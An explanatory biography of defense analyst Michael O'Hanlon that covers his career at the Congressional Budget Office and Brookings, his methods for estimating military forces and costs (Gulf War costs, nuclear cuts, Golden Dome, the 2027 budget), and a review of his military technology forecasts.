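# Michael E. O'Hanlon: career and work as a defense analyst

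## Who is Michael O'Hanlon, and how did he become a defense analyst?

Michael E. O'Hanlon is an American defense analyst and senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He writes about US military strategy, the defense budget and the use of force. As of late 2026, he also holds Brookings' Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy, is director of research in its Foreign Policy program, and directs its Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology. His CV of August 10, 2026 (Brookings, *Michael E. O’Hanlon*, 2026) and his staff page (Brookings, *Michael O'Hanlon*) list all three posts as current.

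Much of his work is force planning. A force planner starts from the wars a country may have to fight, works out how many troops, ships, aircraft and weapons it would need, and estimates what they would cost to buy and keep. In the early 1990s US planners wanted forces that could fight two regional wars at the same time. O'Hanlon thought this wasteful. *O'Hanlon, Michael E*, an encyclopedia.com entry on his early books, recounts that he backed "win-hold-win", an alternative from former defense secretary Les Aspin in which the United States attacks in one region while only defending in the other. That change in assumption alone can justify a smaller military.

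People come to this trade from the armed forces, from history and from political science. O'Hanlon came to it from physics.

### From physics to missile defense

O'Hanlon earned his bachelor's degree in physics at Princeton in 1982, with a thesis on solar physics. The summer before his final year, he worked in the university's Gravity Group, a team of experimental physicists, on an unsuccessful attempt to disprove Einstein's general theory of relativity.

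In July 1982 he joined the Peace Corps and went to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. He taught physics there in French to college and high school students until June 1984.

He was back at Princeton by September 1985 and moved on from physics, his undergraduate subject. He earned a master's degree in engineering in 1987, with a thesis on missile defense, and an MA in 1988, which is on his staff page but not on his CVs. With support from the National Science Foundation, he completed a PhD in public and international affairs in 1991, writing his thesis on US defense planning. Brookings describes his bachelor's and master's degrees as "in the physical sciences", which fits the engineering degree only loosely. To support himself, he worked as a teaching assistant in engineering and politics courses from 1985 to 1989.

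Missile defense was a good subject for someone moving from physics to strategy, because people who understood both were useful in the debate. President Ronald Reagan had launched a large program in 1983 to build defenses against nuclear missiles. People disagreed about the physics, such as whether sensors and interceptors could do the job, and about the strategy, such as whether the Soviet Union would simply build more missiles. In the summer of 1989, O'Hanlon took his first job in the field, spending four months as a research assistant at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where he again assessed missile defenses. The institute is a nonprofit that does technical studies for the Pentagon.

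### The Congressional Budget Office

Later in 1989, two years before finishing his doctorate, O'Hanlon joined the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates costs and analyzes budget choices for the US Congress. He was an analyst in its National Security Division until 1994 and won the agency's Director's Award in 1992. He worked on nuclear weapons, Middle East security and foreign aid, and his reports included ones on the START nuclear arms treaty and the cost of the American deployment before the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie Council's *Michael E. O'Hanlon*, a short biography for one of his talks, describes the job as advising members of Congress on military spending.

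CBO gives a limited kind of advice. It works only for Congress, and its analysts answer questions from members and committees with estimates and lists of options, each with a price, but do not recommend one. A think-tank scholar chooses the question, publishes the answer under their own name and usually recommends what the government should do.

O'Hanlon was doing some of the second kind of work before he left. In 1992, while still at CBO, he published his first book, *The Art of War in the Age of Peace*, in which, according to *O'Hanlon, Michael E*, he proposed to cut US combat forces by 40 to 50 percent and nuclear forces by as much as 90 percent. A CBO report could have priced such cuts as one option among several. It could not have urged them. (He liked the title enough to use it again, with one word changed, for a quite different book in 2021.)

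The two kinds of institution also depend on each other. Think-tank scholars rely on CBO's numbers, which both parties in Congress use, and explain them to a wider public. Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an example from outside defense. As Congress debated that year's large tax and spending bill, the institution's health scholars used CBO's estimates to explain how many people might lose insurance and how much the budget would gain. O'Hanlon had spent five years producing estimates of that sort before he moved to a think tank.

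### Thirty years at Brookings

Brookings was founded in 1916 and describes its mission as providing nonpartisan research to decision-makers. O'Hanlon joined in October 1994. His CVs list him as a senior fellow from that month, but they put all his later titles on the same line with the same start date, so other records are needed to trace how his position changed.

In January 2002 Brookings awarded the Sydney Stein, Jr. Chair in International Security jointly to O'Hanlon and Ivo Daalder, a colleague who had worked at the National Security Council and had written a book on the Kosovo war with him. A think tank chair is like a university chair without the teaching: it is named for a donor, whose money helps pay for the scholar's time and research. Stein had been a Brookings trustee for three decades. Brookings (2002) announced that the money would let the two men expand their existing research.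 O'Hanlon's plans for the next six months all concerned the aftermath of September 11: the future role of the Coast Guard, air defense inside the United States, and defense against cruise missiles.

He became director of research in 2009. Brookings' *Martin Indyk Named Vice President and Director of Foreign Policy Studies* (2009), a September 11 news release, defines the post as "overseeing the Foreign Policy research agenda". A vice president runs the Foreign Policy program itself; in 2009 that was Martin Indyk, a former ambassador to Israel. A research director in a think tank typically helps decide what the program will study and guides colleagues' manuscripts through review, while continuing to write. O'Hanlon has held the post for seventeen years and has published books throughout.

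O'Hanlon became the first holder of the Knight Chair in 2021. Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike and a Brookings trustee, endowed the chair through a $15 million gift to the Foreign Policy program, which Brookings called its largest ever from an individual to a single research program. The gift also paid for five years of work at the Center on Security, Strategy, and Technology, which took the name of Strobe Talbott, the institution's president from 2002 to 2017. The announcement is undated, so the year comes from other documents. O'Hanlon's February 2019 CV, Brookings' *Michael E. O’Hanlon*, still lists the Stein Chair. A 2021 speaker biography, Stand Together's *Michael O'Hanlon*, describes him as already directing the center and says he "will be" the first Knight Chair. His next CV, Brookings' *Michael E. O’Hanlon* (2021), dated October 12, 2021, shows him holding it. The Stein name has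 since passed to Philip Gordon, another scholar at the center.

The center studies a wider range of subjects than O'Hanlon does. According to Brookings' *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology*, the center's scholars study defense budgets, war planning and nuclear doctrine, as well as alliances, arms control, and nonstate armed groups, including terrorists and criminal networks. The center also hosts a group of rising US military officers each year.

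All of this depends on gifts to Brookings from individuals, foundations, corporations and governments, which is an obvious worry when an analyst tells the government which weapons to buy. O'Hanlon's 1995 book called for canceling the F-22 fighter, which would have mattered to an aircraft manufacturer. Brookings has published its list of donors every year since 1983 and refuses anonymity to companies and governments, so readers can at least check who pays. Its *Research independence and integrity policies* gives scholars the final word on methods and conclusions, bars them from lobbying or promoting a donor's interests, and requires them to follow a policy on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Brookings itself takes no position on any issue, so O'Hanlon's defense budget recommendations are his alone.

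Those are good rules for stopping a donor from pressing an author to change a finding. They can do less about the choice of subjects, since it is easier for a think tank to study what someone is willing to fund. Knight's gift seems fairly harmless in this respect, because he made his fortune in sportswear and the interest he expressed in the announcement was in good relations among the great powers.

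O'Hanlon is best known to the public as a commentator. According to his CVs, he has written hundreds of newspaper opinion pieces, testified frequently to Congress, and made more than 4,000 television and radio appearances since September 11, 2001. The broadcast figure was already 4,000 in February 2019 and has not changed since, so the true number is presumably much higher.

### Teaching

O'Hanlon has taught part-time at seven universities alongside his job at Brookings. He puts exact years on only four of these posts.

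| University | Dates | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 1996 to the present | Adjunct professor |
| Princeton | 2001 to 2017 | Visiting lecturer |
| Johns Hopkins | Current in 2012, since ended | Adjunct professor |
| Syracuse | 2015 to 2019 | Adjunct professor |
| Denver | Current around 2017, since ended | Adjunct professor |
| Georgetown | 2018 to the present | Adjunct professor, Center for Security Studies |
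| George Washington | Current in 2021, since ended | Professional lecturer |

Published biographies differ on some of this, mostly because nobody has updated them. His faculty page at Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA), *Michael O'Hanlon*, still lists him as teaching at Princeton, Syracuse and Denver, but its newest works are from 2017. His CVs omit his posts at Johns Hopkins, Denver and George Washington, so the Johns Hopkins date comes from Executive Gov's *Profile* (2012).

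Sources disagree about when O'Hanlon began teaching at Georgetown. The encyclopedia.com entry gives 1996, while his CVs list 1996 for Columbia and 2018 for Georgetown. The CVs are more trustworthy, because the entry's compiler also credited him with two anthropology volumes edited by a British anthropologist of the same name, and probably attached the Columbia date to the wrong university. But the entry dates from about 2005 and lists Georgetown as a current post, so he may also have taught there for a time in those years.

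He is also a Lampert Scholar at Colgate University in upstate New York.

### Advisory boards and Forum AI

O'Hanlon has been an outside adviser to the government, serving on the State Department's International Security Advisory Board in 2008 and 2009, the Central Intelligence Agency's external advisory board in 2011 and 2012, and the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board from 2021 to 2025. He joined these boards under presidents of both parties.

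Since 1985, the Defense Policy Board, a panel of private citizens, has given the secretary of defense independent advice on strategy and planning. When O'Hanlon joined, it had 19 members and was chaired by former secretary of state Madeleine Albright, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. His membership ended on April 23, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of all the Pentagon advisory committees covered by a 45-day review. In the one-page dismissal memo, the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Hegseth wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes".

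The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025) reported that the Pentagon announced the dismissals only after Dan Caldwell, an aide whom Hegseth had fired, complained in a widely watched interview that the policy board was full of people hostile to President Trump. But the review was already under way, and President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had made similar dismissals when he took office. Nothing in the memo concerned O'Hanlon in particular, and his dismissal should not be read as a verdict on his advice. The department renewed the board in August 2025, and in 2026 Hegseth appointed 15 new members, including the technology investor Marc Andreessen, with the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026).

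O'Hanlon's most recent outside work was as a consultant to Forum AI in the spring of 2026. The company tests how chatbots handle contested subjects such as geopolitics, politics and mental health. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety at Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that the company had raised $3 million and charged clients a monthly fee for access to a network of more than 500 experts.

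The experts read the answers that systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give to difficult questions, and judge whether the tone and balance are right and whether an important point of view is missing. According to Forum AI, they also write new material where several systems fall short on the same subject, and supply analysis when major news breaks, often within minutes. The company uses their judgments to train "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' answers, so that a person doesn't have to check every reply. Some of the experts receive a fee and some hold shares in the company. O'Hanlon's arrangement was short, and had ended by April 2026, according to his staff page.

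## How does he work out what forces a country needs and what they cost?

O'Hanlon estimates the forces that each likely war or mission would require. He then adds the units that rest and train while others are away, plus the people and bases that support them, and calculates what the whole force would cost over a number of years. Each step involves some guesswork, and a mistake about which wars to expect affects every later step.

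O'Hanlon has written two books that teach this kind of analysis. *The Science of War* (2009) covers defense budgets, combat models, logistics and military technology, and *Defense 101* (2021) covers much of the same material for readers with less background. His method is easiest to follow in the reports he worked on at the Congressional Budget Office, where he had to show his calculations.

### The cost of the Gulf War

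After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) how much this would add to defense spending. CBO's *Costs of Operation Desert Shield* is dated January 1991, the month the war began. In it, Michael Miller and two colleagues estimated the cost of keeping the troops there without fighting, and O'Hanlon estimated the cost of a war.

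He tried to count only added costs. The United States pays its full-time soldiers wherever they are, so he left out their ordinary pay, but he included hostile-fire pay and the wages of reservists called to active duty.

The Pentagon had released no forecast of the war, so O'Hanlon collected other people's. Joshua Epstein of Brookings expected between 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties (dead and wounded). The Center for Defense Information, which assumed a land campaign against Baghdad, expected 40,000 to 45,000. O'Hanlon built two cases from forecasts like these. In the short war, which lasts less than a month, the United States suffers 3,000 casualties and loses 200 tanks and 100 aircraft. In the long war, which lasts up to six months, it suffers 45,000 casualties and loses 900 tanks, 600 aircraft and five ships.

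| Added cost, in billions of 1991 dollars | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Military pay | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Operations and maintenance | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Replacing tanks, aircraft and ships | 4.5 | 27.8 |
| Replacing missiles and ammunition | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Medical care and compensation | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Basic support, including moving troops | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Total, rounded | 28 | 86 |

Lost equipment was fairly easy to price. O'Hanlon put each aircraft at $25 million and every 300 tanks at $3 billion. The tank figure also covered the helicopters and other equipment an armored division would lose along with its tanks.

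Operations and maintenance, which includes supplies, spare parts and repairs, was harder to estimate. He took the Pentagon's estimate of these added costs in the Vietnam War, subtracted the part that came from having a larger military, and divided by the number of American casualties. Then he raised the result by 3 percent for each year since, because equipment had grown more complex. This gave about $350,000 per casualty, or roughly $1 billion for the short war and $15 billion for the long one. The number of casualties stands in for the length and intensity of the fighting. He checked this against the Korean War, where the cost per casualty may have been a quarter to a half higher, and against Air Force models, which yielded estimates of $1 billion to $3 billion for each month of intensive combat.

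The war lasted six weeks and cost $61.1 billion before allied contributions, according to the House Budget Committee Democratic Staff's *Cost of the 1991 Gulf War* (2006), which used Pentagon figures. That is well inside O'Hanlon's range, but the top of the range was three times the bottom, and the war did not much resemble either case. About 150 Americans died in action and fewer than 500 were wounded. At $350,000 each, those casualties would add only about $200 million to operating costs, yet the whole war cost more than twice his low estimate. His estimate and the final total don't cover exactly the same things (the final total includes the deployment in 1990), but casualties were clearly a poor guide to the cost of moving and supplying a huge force that won quickly.

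Trevor Dupuy, a retired Army colonel, had come closer on casualties. One of the twelve scenarios he considered was an air campaign that won the war with fewer than 1,000 American casualties. CBO left it out because it was only one of the twelve and the other analysts all expected substantial ground combat.

O'Hanlon and his colleagues had written that "no one can estimate the cost of war with confidence" and asked readers to treat their figures as rough guides. They were also unsure how much the allies would pay. The allies had contributed about $6 billion by January 2 and eventually gave $48.4 billion in cash. That money, together with help in kind and the Pentagon's decision not to replace some equipment, left the United States with a net bill of $2.1 billion.

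### The savings from fewer nuclear weapons

O'Hanlon's next large subject at CBO was nuclear forces. Reischauer, the agency's director, presented the main figures to the Senate in September 1991, ahead of a forthcoming study (Reischauer, 1991). That study was almost certainly *The START treaty and beyond* (Congressional Budget Office, 1991), which O'Hanlon wrote with David Mosher and which was published that October.

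START was a treaty to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. It would save a few hundred million dollars a year at most, because the government's existing plans already included most of the cuts. The Congressional Budget Office therefore estimated the savings from four steps that went beyond the treaty. It measured those savings against planned spending of about $50 billion a year and averaged them over 15 years.

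| Option | Long-range warheads | Shorter-range warheads | Savings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the largest land-based missiles | 10,500 | 10,000 | $2.3 billion |
| Moderate cut | 6,000 | 4,000 | $9.3 billion |
| Deep cut | 3,000 | 2,000 | $14.3 billion |
| Deepest cut | 1,000 | 0 | $16.7 billion |

The deepest cut removes more than 90 percent of long-range warheads but saves only a third of the money. Some costs, such as cleaning up nuclear waste, stay the same however few warheads remain. Smaller forces also rely more on mobile launchers, which are harder for an enemy to destroy but cost more. The last step, from 3,000 warheads to 1,000, saves just $2.4 billion a year, too little to justify it on budget grounds alone.

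Whether 1,000 warheads are enough depends on what they are for. CBO expected about 600 of them to survive a Soviet first strike, while American war plans apparently listed some 8,000 Soviet targets. Hitting every target would take far more than 1,000 warheads, but 1,000 are enough if the threat to destroy several hundred targets would prevent an attack. CBO did not choose between these views, but O'Hanlon leaned toward very deep cuts in his own 1992 book.

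O'Hanlon kept studying nuclear weapons until he left the Congressional Budget Office. In *Implementing START II*, O'Hanlon, Bryton and Hall (1993) estimated the cost of different ways to carry out the arms treaty; O'Hanlon devised most of the options. *The Bomb's Custodians* (1994), requested by Senator Mark Hatfield, examined the laboratories that design and maintain the warheads. According to FYI's *CBO Paper Looks at DOE’s Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1994), it offered three lower-budget alternatives to the Clinton administration's plan.

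### The size of the Army

The size of the army a country needs depends on how long its missions last as well as how large they are. Suppose a mission needs four brigades, units of several thousand soldiers each, for many years. If each brigade spends one year deployed and two years at home to rest and train, the mission takes twelve brigades. Shortening the time at home to one year reduces the number to eight, but the soldiers will be more tired and less well trained, and more of them may quit. In a short war the army can send nearly everyone at once, so a modest mission that lasts a decade can tie up as many units as a much larger short war.

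In *The Future of Land Warfare* (2015), O'Hanlon proposed an Army able to fight one large war while contributing to two smaller, longer missions with allies. He thought this would take about a million soldiers, counting the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army was already about that size, so in practice he was arguing against further cuts. His scenarios included a Russian threat to the Baltic states, a crisis in Korea, and a disaster in South Asia made worse by fighting. He argued that the United States could not count on staying out of all of these places, though he did not predict that American troops would go to any of them.

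The Obama administration took the opposite view in its 2012 defense guidance, announcing that it would no longer size US forces for large, prolonged stability operations. After Iraq and Afghanistan, few politicians wanted another such mission, and the money could go to ships and aircraft for the Pacific. In July 2026, Mara Karlin, a former assistant secretary of defense and a Brookings colleague of O'Hanlon's, suggested cutting the number of soldiers as the Pentagon uses more AI. She was speaking at a panel he moderated, which Brookings published as *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

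The disagreement is mostly about risk. Keeping a large army for a war that never happens wastes a lot of money, since each soldier needs pay, housing and health care every year, but a country that cuts too many soldiers may need years to recruit and train replacements. O'Hanlon worries more about cutting too far. He has a point that governments are bad at predicting where they will send troops, although having a large army may also make it easier to start a long mission.

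### Missile defense, from 1991 to Golden Dome

O'Hanlon has written about missile defense since his master's thesis, and for most of that time he has favored a small system. The nuclear options that CBO priced in 1991 already included missile defenses of several sizes. The government then planned a system called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, with about 750 interceptors at six ground sites and more in space, to stop an accidental or unauthorized attack of up to 200 warheads. Three of CBO's four options banned space interceptors, and the option with the deepest cuts allowed only 100 interceptors on the ground. An accidental launch is a smaller problem if each missile carries just one warhead, so a smaller defense may be enough.

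He returned to the idea in 2001 in a book with the foreign policy scholar James Lindsay, *Defending America: The Case for Limited National Missile Defense*. Brookings' *Defending America* (2001), a shorter piece, made the case for the same plan to the new president, George W. Bush. It argued that missiles were spreading to more countries and some defensive technology was becoming available, but that the United States did not need a large, expensive system or an immediate break with the 1972 treaty that sharply limited such defenses. Bush withdrew from the treaty the following year, but the system the country built is small, with 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to protect against North Korea.

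In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious defense of the whole country, which he later named Golden Dome. It was to include weapons in space and to work against Russia and China as well as North Korea. O'Hanlon responded that March in Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America*. The plan's original name came from Israel's Iron Dome, which typically hits weapons about 10 miles away. Israel covers about 8,000 square miles and the United States almost 4 million, so he calculated that the same coverage would take tens of thousands of batteries. That may be a little high. A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, which implies at least 12,000 batteries before allowing for overlap, still far too many to buy.

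Space weapons have a different problem, because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of any particular enemy missile. O'Hanlon assumed that only one in 20 would be in the right place at a given moment, which he considered fairly optimistic. Engineers call this the absentee ratio. In his example, an enemy launches 500 objects at once and each satellite carries a laser with enough fuel for 20 shots. The defender needs 25 lasers in position, and therefore 500 in orbit. Each would need a mirror and pointing system at least as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's, so he put the total cost at perhaps $500 billion.

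The price per laser is the weakest number here, because he based it on a comparison with a single telescope. If mass production halved that price, the total would also fall by half. The absentee ratio is much harder to improve because it comes from the physics of orbits. It also affects space-based interceptor rockets. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* estimates that stopping 50 to 100 missiles would take thousands or tens of thousands of these interceptors. An enemy can respond to any of these systems by building more missiles or adding decoys.

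O'Hanlon preferred a proposal from Robert Soofer of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, to protect important military sites and some cities. Such a defense could stop a small or accidental attack, with less risk of setting off an arms race. It is close to the limited defense he had supported in 2001, but would also counter drones and limited strikes meant to coerce the United States.

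The administration's $175 billion estimate for Golden Dome has since become harder to believe. CBO projects about $1.2 trillion over two decades, according to Brookings' *Golden Dome* (2026), the notice for an August event at O'Hanlon's center. Supporters of the program can reply that existing defenses are very thin. *Why Golden Dome for America*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the case for it strong but says the administration has largely failed to make it. O'Hanlon agrees that the country could use more protection than 44 interceptors provide, but he doubts that it can buy protection from a full Russian or Chinese attack. At the July 2026 budget panel, he listed $17.5 billion for Golden Dome among the administration's requests but gave no opinion of the program.

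### How much the Pentagon should get

O'Hanlon wanted large cuts after the Cold War, and two decades later *Defense Budgets and American Power* (O'Hanlon 2010) still set out a plan to save $60 billion a year, or 10 percent. By 2016 he supported modest growth, in *U.S. Defense Strategy and the Defense Budget* (O'Hanlon 2016). In a 2023 paper (Brookings 2023), he borrowed a phrase from the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and called for "cheap hawks", who would limit the growth of the Pentagon's budget without cutting it, because the world had become more dangerous.

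The Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, went far beyond that, at $1.5 trillion. About $350 billion of this would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The national defense budget for 2026 was about $1.0 trillion, a little over 3 percent of the economy. That included nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy but not veterans' benefits, which cost over $300 billion more.

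In *The Right Way to Increase Defense Spending*, published in The National Interest in March 2026, O'Hanlon wrote that a $1.5 trillion annual defense budget was "more than we need and more than we can afford", with the federal deficit already at $2 trillion a year. He still saw a case for modest growth above inflation. If the president insisted on $1.5 trillion, O'Hanlon suggested adding $100 billion a year for five years to reach it. This would save $1 trillion compared with going to $1.5 trillion at once and staying there, and would give the armed forces and their suppliers more time to spend the money well.

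At the July panel he credited the administration with trying to rebuild the defense industry, which would get $113 billion of the $350 billion. But he opposed the administration's new battleship because building it would take scarce shipyards and skilled workers away from submarines. He thought military pay was about right and training was generally good. When he asked Karlin how much her proposed cuts would save, she agreed that it was a single-digit percentage of the budget. So he has little sympathy for the idea that cutting waste could pay for a large increase.

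Others want to spend more. Breaking Defense's *To finance the $1.5T defense budget, push for $600B in reconciliation* (2026), by two analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, says the Pentagon could realistically use a $600 billion increase to modernize and improve readiness. Beaver (2026), in *President Trump’s Potential $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, would spend the extra money on more ships, planes and munitions. But Todd Harrison, also of the American Enterprise Institute, told O'Hanlon's panel that the administration had first picked the total, at 5 percent of the previous year's GDP, and then told the Pentagon to come up with spending to match. O'Hanlon instead starts with the missions, works out what forces they require, and then estimates what those forces cost.

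Critics on the other side object to the total itself. Center for American Progress' *The President’s $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Will Not Make the Country Safer* (2026) says the request doesn't fit any strategy well and is the largest one-year increase since the Korean War. CRFB's *A $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Could Mean Nearly $7 Trillion in Higher Debt*, from a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, estimates that the request would add $6.9 trillion to the national debt through 2036, including interest. The administration projected that Pentagon funding would fall to $1.3 trillion in 2028, but the Quincy Institute (2026), which favors a more restrained foreign policy, doubts this because governments rarely cut military plans they have just expanded. O'Hanlon's gradual path would end at the same $1.5 trillion that these critics reject, though Congress could decide each year whether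 to stop earlier.

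## How does he forecast military technology, and how well have his forecasts held up?

Every plan for future forces includes a guess about the weapons they will use. A fighter or a submarine can take 20 years to develop and then serve for another 30, so a planner who expects it to be obsolete by then will buy something else. O'Hanlon has forecast military technology twice, for 2000 to 2020 and for 2020 to 2040. He later graded the first forecast himself, which few forecasters do, and enough has happened to start checking the second.

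### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1990s many American strategists believed a revolution in military affairs (RMA) was beginning. They expected new technology to change warfare as radically as aircraft carriers, blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons had in the 1930s and 1940s. Their favorite evidence was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every 18 to 24 months. Many, including the National Defense Panel of 1997, argued that fields such as rocketry, bioengineering and ground vehicles were starting to advance at a similar pace.

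The debate affected force structure because some advocates wanted the United States to cut combat units, overseas deployments and peace operations and spend the money on research and experiments. If they were right, a country that kept its old forces might lose to one that had modernized, but if they were wrong, the United States would give up troops it needed and gain no advantage in return.

O'Hanlon thought they were wrong. Computers were clearly improving very fast, but he saw little sign that engines or armor were. In *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), he checked the claim one technology at a time.

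### How the method works

He divided military technology into 29 categories, such as sonar, jet engines, explosives and computer software. For each, he began with physics to see what was possible, then read the scientific and engineering literature to find out what researchers were working on. He took his draft estimates to experts, some of them at the national weapons laboratories. He forecast 20 years ahead because large weapons take about that long to develop, which means much of what an army will use in 20 years is already in a laboratory.

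O'Hanlon gives each category one of three grades. Moderate change means an improvement of a few percent, or roughly 20 percent at most, in speed, range or some other important measure. High change means an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 percent. Revolutionary change lets a military do important things it could not attempt before. O'Hanlon admits the grades are subjective.

His training in physics was most useful for ruling out forecasts. For example, he could reject some RMA advocates' prediction that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, which would have made submarines obsolete. Light and radio waves travel at most 100 to 200 meters through water, and sonar was already a mature technology.

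The curvature of the Earth sets another limit, for which O'Hanlon gives a simple rule in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018):

radar horizon in miles ≈ 90 × √(altitude in miles)

The rule comes from the Pythagorean theorem. A line from the radar to the horizon touches the Earth's surface at a right angle to the Earth's radius. The length of that line is close to the square root of the Earth's diameter times the radar's altitude. Because the diameter is about 8,000 miles, the range in miles is about 90 times the square root of the altitude in miles. An aircraft 9 miles up can see a ship 270 miles away but not one at 300 miles. A satellite at 400 miles can see about 1,800 miles. The atmosphere bends radar waves a little, which can add as much as 30 percent to the range, but an aircraft must still fly four times as high to see twice as far.

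This sort of reasoning is very useful for showing what one radar cannot do, but less useful for predicting what an army might do with a hundred cheap drones that each carry a cheap radar.

### His own report card

O'Hanlon went back over all 29 forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, published in 2018.

| Grade in 2000 | Categories | Unchanged in 2018 | Changed in 2018 |
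|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 (computer hardware and software) | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles up to high |

He gave himself an A-minus for his forecasts. He had mainly argued that no broad revolution was coming, and by his own account none came. Stealth aircraft and precision weapons had spread and improved, but both existed before 2000. Finding submarines, stopping missiles and fighting insurgents on foot were still very hard.

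His individual grades were less accurate. In 2018 he kept 19 of the 29 but changed all eight "high" forecasts. For example, he had expected rapid progress in detectors for chemical and biological weapons, but in 2018 most could still test for only one agent at a time. Forecasting "moderate" in all 29 cases would have matched 24 of his 2018 grades, five more than his actual forecasts did.

That forecaster would also have missed the only three categories that O'Hanlon later judged revolutionary, which were in computers and robotics. Counting correct forecasts also gives jet fuel the same weight as software, which makes little sense. A fairer test is whether he could tell fast-moving technologies from slow ones. Three of the ten technologies he expected to exceed "moderate" progress did so, compared with two of the other nineteen. So he had some skill, though the numbers are small and he judged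 the results himself.

O'Hanlon grades some of his original forecasts generously. He reports that the best infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier, yet he left optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because infrared light still cannot pass through water, soil or metal. That is true, but he defines the grade by performance, and a soldier with a much better night sight can do more even if he still can't see through a wall.

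### Why he missed drones and hacking

O'Hanlon identifies two failures in his forecasts. He rated robotics "high" when it deserved "revolutionary", and he did not foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become by depending on computers.

The drones of the 2000s combined small processors, satellite navigation, cameras and radio links. These technologies improved at different rates, and O'Hanlon had graded each one separately, so he missed how much they could do together. War also sped up the adoption of drones. After September 11 the United States was hunting small groups of people across several countries, and drones could watch for hours without risking a pilot. By 2018 the Pentagon had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles.

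O'Hanlon forecast computer technology correctly, but he did not foresee that armed forces would put software into almost everything they owned and pay little attention to who might break into it. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period. A retired Army logistician told him that the Army often didn't know where its supplies were in the 1991 Gulf War and did much better in Iraq in 2003, but that a cyberattack could return it to the dark ages. The table doesn't include this error because cyber vulnerability was not one of the 29 categories.

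Both mistakes occurred because the method looks at inventions, while what matters in a war is how an organization uses several of them at once. O'Hanlon draws this lesson himself, but it is hard to act on because nothing limits what a clever or careless general staff will do in the way that physics limits what a radar can detect.

### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

For his second forecast, O'Hanlon kept the 29 categories and added ten: offensive cyber operations, networks of connected devices, quantum computing, artificial intelligence and big data, battery-powered engines, satellites, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing, and drugs and devices that enhance human performance.

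This time he expects more change. He thinks computers and robotics will keep advancing fast and that AI will see breakthroughs too. He says very rapid advances are also possible in lasers, reusable rockets, hypersonic missiles, unmanned submarines, biological pathogens, nanomaterials and rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. He expects most sensors and large vehicles to improve slowly, as before.

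Part of his reasoning is political. In the 2000s the United States mostly fought enemies who could not jam its radios or attack its satellites. China and Russia can do both, and they have the money to compete in developing new weapons. Armed forces with serious rivals have more reason to use what their laboratories invent.

The added cyber category fills the worst gap in the first forecast. He still grades each technology alone, so the grades don't account for combinations, but he addresses these in the text by describing swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate with one another. He cautiously concludes that all this "may or may not add up to a revolution", which no event could prove wrong. His forecasts for particular technologies are easier to test.

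### Robotic submarines off Riga

His most detailed example is in Brookings' *The role of AI in future warfare*, which draws on his 2019 book *The Senkaku Paradox*. In the scenario, Russia seizes a village in eastern Estonia or Latvia, and NATO sends a large force by sea to take it back. O'Hanlon asks how many unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) Russia would need to make the port of Riga too dangerous to approach.

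The water near the port is about 40 miles wide. He imagines a line of UUVs three to five miles offshore, each armed with something like the American Mark 48 torpedo, which can typically lock on to a ship from 4,000 yards, or about 2.3 miles. Each UUV would cover some 4.5 miles of the line, so nine could cover the full width. He prefers one per mile, or 40 in all, so that four or five could attack the same ship. He estimates that several such lines would take 200 to 500 UUVs and cost no more than several hundred million dollars.

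The numbers are generous, because earlier in the piece he suggests multiplying the basic requirement by two, three or four to allow for losses, which gives at most 160.

His price of around $1 million each is more doubtful. O'Hanlon notes that a decade earlier drug smugglers were building semisubmersible boats for less than that, with room for 10 tons of cargo. But a smuggler's boat has a crew and no weapons, and a single Mark 48 torpedo costs several million dollars. Even at $5 million each, his force would cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion, which Russia could afford, so his conclusion would still hold.

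The bigger difficulty is that each device must travel from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, wait perhaps for weeks, and then distinguish a troop transport from a ferry without human help. O'Hanlon says that existing batteries can power the journey, but waiting and attacking take energy too. He also cites a 2013 RAND study that rated the maturity of such networks between 1 and 3 on a nine-point scale.

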